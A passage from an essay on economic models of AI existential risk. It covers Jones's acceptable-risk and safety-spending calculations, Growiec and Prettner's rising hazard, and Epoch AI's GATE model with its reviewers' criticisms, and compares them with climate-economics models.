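Longer lives raise the acceptable risk even more than higher consumption does. In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the value of extra years doesn't diminish as the value of extra consumption does. Ignoring discounting, a person could accept a 50% chance of death in return for a life twice as long. Greater patience, which usually makes a planner more cautious, can therefore make a planner accept more risk. When Jones cuts the discount rate to nearly zero, the acceptable risk in the case of infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with η at 2. If AI also halves the death rate,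 the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because a patient planner gives more weight to the added years.

The halved death rate and the other benefits of AI in the model are all assumptions. The model also compares only two choices, adopting AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until research has made AI safer, and a society that can wait should refuse some gambles that are acceptable in his table. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a blog post, adds pauses to his model. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code used to produce the table of best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

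### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. The paper begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease that would kill about 0.3% of people. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

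How much of this people should actually spend depends on whether the money works. Jones writes the risk of extinction as

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if people spend nothing, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. His baseline is a 1% risk at the end of ten years, half of it removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

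With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones counts only the lives of people already alive. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
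| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

He also drew the inputs at random 10 million times, with risks between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the draws, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The 8.1% average has the same weakness that Cai found in averages of carbon taxes, because the planner in each draw faces no uncertainty. Under Jones's formula and ranges, a government that must choose one budget without knowing the risk or how well spending works should spend roughly 11%.

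### A hazard that grows with the economy

A constant hazard may be the wrong assumption, because if AI drives growth, a bigger AI economy may also be more dangerous. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) therefore lets the hazard rise with consumption. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount every year when consumption grows by a constant percentage.

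Suppose consumption grows by 10% a year and the hazard rises from zero to 1% in year 20 and 2% in year 40. The chance of surviving 40 years is 67%, the same as with Jones's constant 1%, but the chance of surviving 80 years is 20%, compared with 45% if the hazard stays at 1%. In another version, Growiec and Prettner put a ceiling on the hazard, so that it levels off however rich people become.

As with the exponent in a climate damage function, no data can tell these versions apart.

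Growiec and Prettner nevertheless agree with Jones that η matters most. They find a real trade-off between growth and survival only when η is around 1 or lower. In that range, people tolerate much more risk, and how much depends heavily on how fast AI makes the economy grow. The agreement is not independent evidence, because both papers use the same family of utility functions.

### An integrated assessment model for AI

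Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, borrowed a term from climate economics to describe its model *GATE* (2025) as "an integrated assessment model for AI automation". Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, three of the people Epoch AI credits with building it, also wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

GATE has three linked parts:

1. Money spent on chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", the number of calculations available for AI, adjusted for improvements in software.
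2. Effective compute determines what share of all the tasks in the economy AI can do, and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
3. Human and digital workers, together with buildings and machines, produce the world's output. Part of this output pays for more compute, and the cycle begins again.

A single planner divides output each year between consumption, ordinary investment and AI so as to maximise the discounted utility of consumption.

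The published tables list 37 parameters, plus five more for optional additions to the model. One of the most important is the number of calculations needed to train an AI system that can do every task. Its default value is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Users can set it anywhere between 10³³ and 10⁴¹ calculations, a 100-million-fold range. Another parameter sets how much the tasks still done by humans hold back the rest. At the default value, unlimited free labour for a third of all tasks would not quite double what the whole workforce produces.

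None of GATE's parameters represents a catastrophe, and its planner maximises consumption in a world where AI cannot kill anybody, start a war or escape control. Users can limit the size of training runs to imitate regulation, but the limit can only slow growth because the model contains no danger for it to reduce. This is like running DICE with the cost of cutting emissions but no damage function.

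The option for side effects of research has the same bias. It covers benefits that AI companies fail to capture, which lead them to invest too little. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that AI research can also have harmful side effects, such as losing control of weapons or creating biological hazards. Companies do not pay for these harms, so they may be investing too much. He suggested modeling such effects as taxes or subsidies on investment.

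### Growth of 23% in 2027

With its default settings, GATE projects world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both helped build the model, confirm this figure in *AI and explosive growth redux* but call it extremely unlikely to prove correct. In their simulations, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do just 30% of tasks.

The forecast for 2027 cannot be tested yet, but the investment forecast has already proved wrong. The planner in GATE would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. The model's builders estimated that major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth of that. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they admit that they cannot fully explain the gap and that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see.

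Epoch AI added three features to make the results less extreme. Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who lose their tasks cannot move to others. Even with all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho were reluctant to keep adding obstacles because at some point they would just be forcing the model to give the answer they expected. This fair worry echoes Pindyck's complaint about climate models.

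Two economists, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, reviewed GATE on their podcast. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they put the chance of more than 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the paper. Their main complaints were about the equations:

- The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, and they saw little justification for that shape.
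- Any two tasks substitute for each other equally well, so the model needs one number for how easily trimming hedges can replace driving a bus.
- Automating every task would require an enormous number of robots, which GATE does not treat separately from other machines.
- AI never improves the productivity of machines or leads to inventions outside computing, which makes growth too slow in the long run.

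Fradkin changed a parameter that controls how early automation starts on the way to full automation, and the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell set the compute required for full automation to the most pessimistic value the model permits and still got 10% growth in 2030. He objected that the model should allow for a future in which AI does not transform the economy.

Potlogea and Ho claim that fast growth is a robust result because they found it under many parameter settings. But every setting assumes that AI can do any task once it has enough compute, which weakens their claim. Varying the parameters cannot test an assumption that all the runs share. Pindyck made the same objection to Monte Carlo analysis.

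Golub was more favourable, though he also criticised the fixed relationship between human and AI work, since AI systems that now assist experienced staff may later supervise or replace them. He thought that writing down equations gives economists "a starting point to argue about". Benzell and Fradkin similarly concluded that GATE is a poor forecasting tool but helps economists and technologists discuss the same assumptions. The reviews support this. Within weeks of GATE's release, Benzell and Fradkin could say which curve they disbelieved, whereas Carlsmith's readers could only replace one probability with another.

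### Made-up functions and missing data

Pindyck's charge that modellers invent their functions applies to GATE at least as strongly as to DICE. GATE's builders offer three rough arguments about the limit of software efficiency, which point to 10,000, 10 billion and a trillion times today's level. They call the parameter "highly speculative" and give its default as 10,000 in a table but 100,000 in the text.

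GATE has measurements for some parameters, such as the price of chips and the past pace of software improvement, but little data on how compute translates into automated tasks. That step is the model's main weakness, and it plays the same role as the damage function in a climate model.

Jones's models contain far fewer invented parts. He can calculate the highest acceptable probability of extinction without knowing the actual probability. But in his work on spending, he has to assume how well money reduces the risk, and he has no data for that.

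He also extrapolates. The figure of $10 million for a life reflects how people and governments treat small risks of death, and Jones applies it to a one in three chance that everyone dies. He has to extend it to much richer people as well. All three versions of his utility function give the same value of life today, but they soon diverge:

| Consumption | Value of a year of life, η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
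|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Ten times today's | 8.3 | 69 | 650 |

Climate damage functions diverge in the same way at high temperatures. Jones has somewhat better evidence, because economists can compare how rich and poor people trade money for safety, at least up to today's highest incomes.

### One size of catastrophe

Like FUND, GATE makes no allowance for catastrophe, so Stern's rule that omissions from a model should not become omissions from the argument applies to it. Epoch AI's finding that far more investment in AI would pay off holds only if the benefit of the additional growth outweighs the harm of the additional danger. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge this in a brief remark about harmful side effects.

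Jones's rule gives a rough estimate of the break-even hazard. Growth of 23% is about 20 percentage points above the recent average of 3%, and dividing 20% by a value of life of 6 gives 3.3% a year. If the hazard from AI on that scale were higher, people would be better off without the extra growth, even if GATE's growth forecast were correct.

Jones treats extinction as an event that either happens or doesn't, with an explicit probability, whereas Nordhaus averaged catastrophe into a smooth loss in DICE. Jones also ties the risk of extinction to the growth that causes it. In his model extinction stops growth, while Stern had complained that nothing in DICE could.

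But Jones allows only one size of disaster, as Nordhaus did when he asked his experts about losing a quarter of world income. The calculation leaves out a war that kills a tenth of the population, or a permanent dictatorship. Jones also notes that his planner treats a disaster certain to kill 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance of killing everyone, because a self-interested person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse because it also prevents all future generations. They would accept less risk than his tables suggest, unless they also gave great weight to longer lives for those generations.

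### The curvature of utility again

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the acceptable risk of extinction falls from 35% to 1.9% as η, the curvature of the utility function, rises from about 1 to 3. The objection that results depend on an arbitrary choice of utility function therefore fully applies. Weitzman's climate results were just as sensitive to that choice.

A high η makes both models more cautious, but in Weitzman's it does so by giving more weight to losses in a disaster, and in Jones's by giving less weight to the riches that AI would bring. Jones limits the harm from extinction to the value of the lives lost, so the infinity in Weitzman's model does not arise. Weitzman thought nobody knew where to put such a limit, but Jones bases it on the value that policymakers already place on a life. That number may be wrong for extinction, but Jones did not choose it for this purpose.

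The spending calculation depends much less on η. The planner compares a moderate cut in today's consumption with the value of a life, which Jones fixes separately. In his formula, raising η from 1 to 4 lowers the baseline spending only from 18% to 13% of GDP. A government that cannot decide how averse to risk it should be could still use that result, provided it accepts his assumptions about the extinction risk and how well spending reduces it.

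### Precise answers and break-even answers

A figure such as 15.8% of GDP looks more exact than the inputs behind it. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he cannot give the exact right number. Epoch AI likewise advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions, and its user guide says they are not the organisation's own forecasts. American officials also attached warnings to the carbon price of $21 they published, but agencies used the number anyway. GATE's 23% figure spread in a similar way when Benzell and Fradkin used it to introduce the model to their listeners.

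Letting anyone change the parameters is a partial remedy. A user who distrusts a default can try another value and see how much the answer changes. This does not help a user whose objection calls for a value outside the permitted range, like Benzell's, or concerns something the model leaves out, like Golub's.

Break-even analysis is a better answer to Pindyck, because it requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below some level. It gives a clear answer only when informed opinion is clearly on one side of that level. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10%, depending on the wording. With η at 2 and no improvement in health, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%, so the survey gives a weak reason to stop. With η close to 1, or with a halved death rate, the same survey supports going ahead. The researchers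 were not answering Jones's exact question, but a better survey would not help much, since the decision depends on η and on whether AI would double people's lifespans.

The case for spending something on safety is much stronger. In Jones's approximation, the best amount is zero only if

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to get rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. With everything else unchanged, spending is worthwhile unless the risk is below about 0.3%, which is far lower than most of the researchers' estimates.

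If the risk is 5%, W rises to about 3, and some spending is worthwhile as long as spending a whole year's GDP would remove more than about 3% of the removable risk. That threshold is low, but there is no experimental or historical evidence to show whether safety research meets it.
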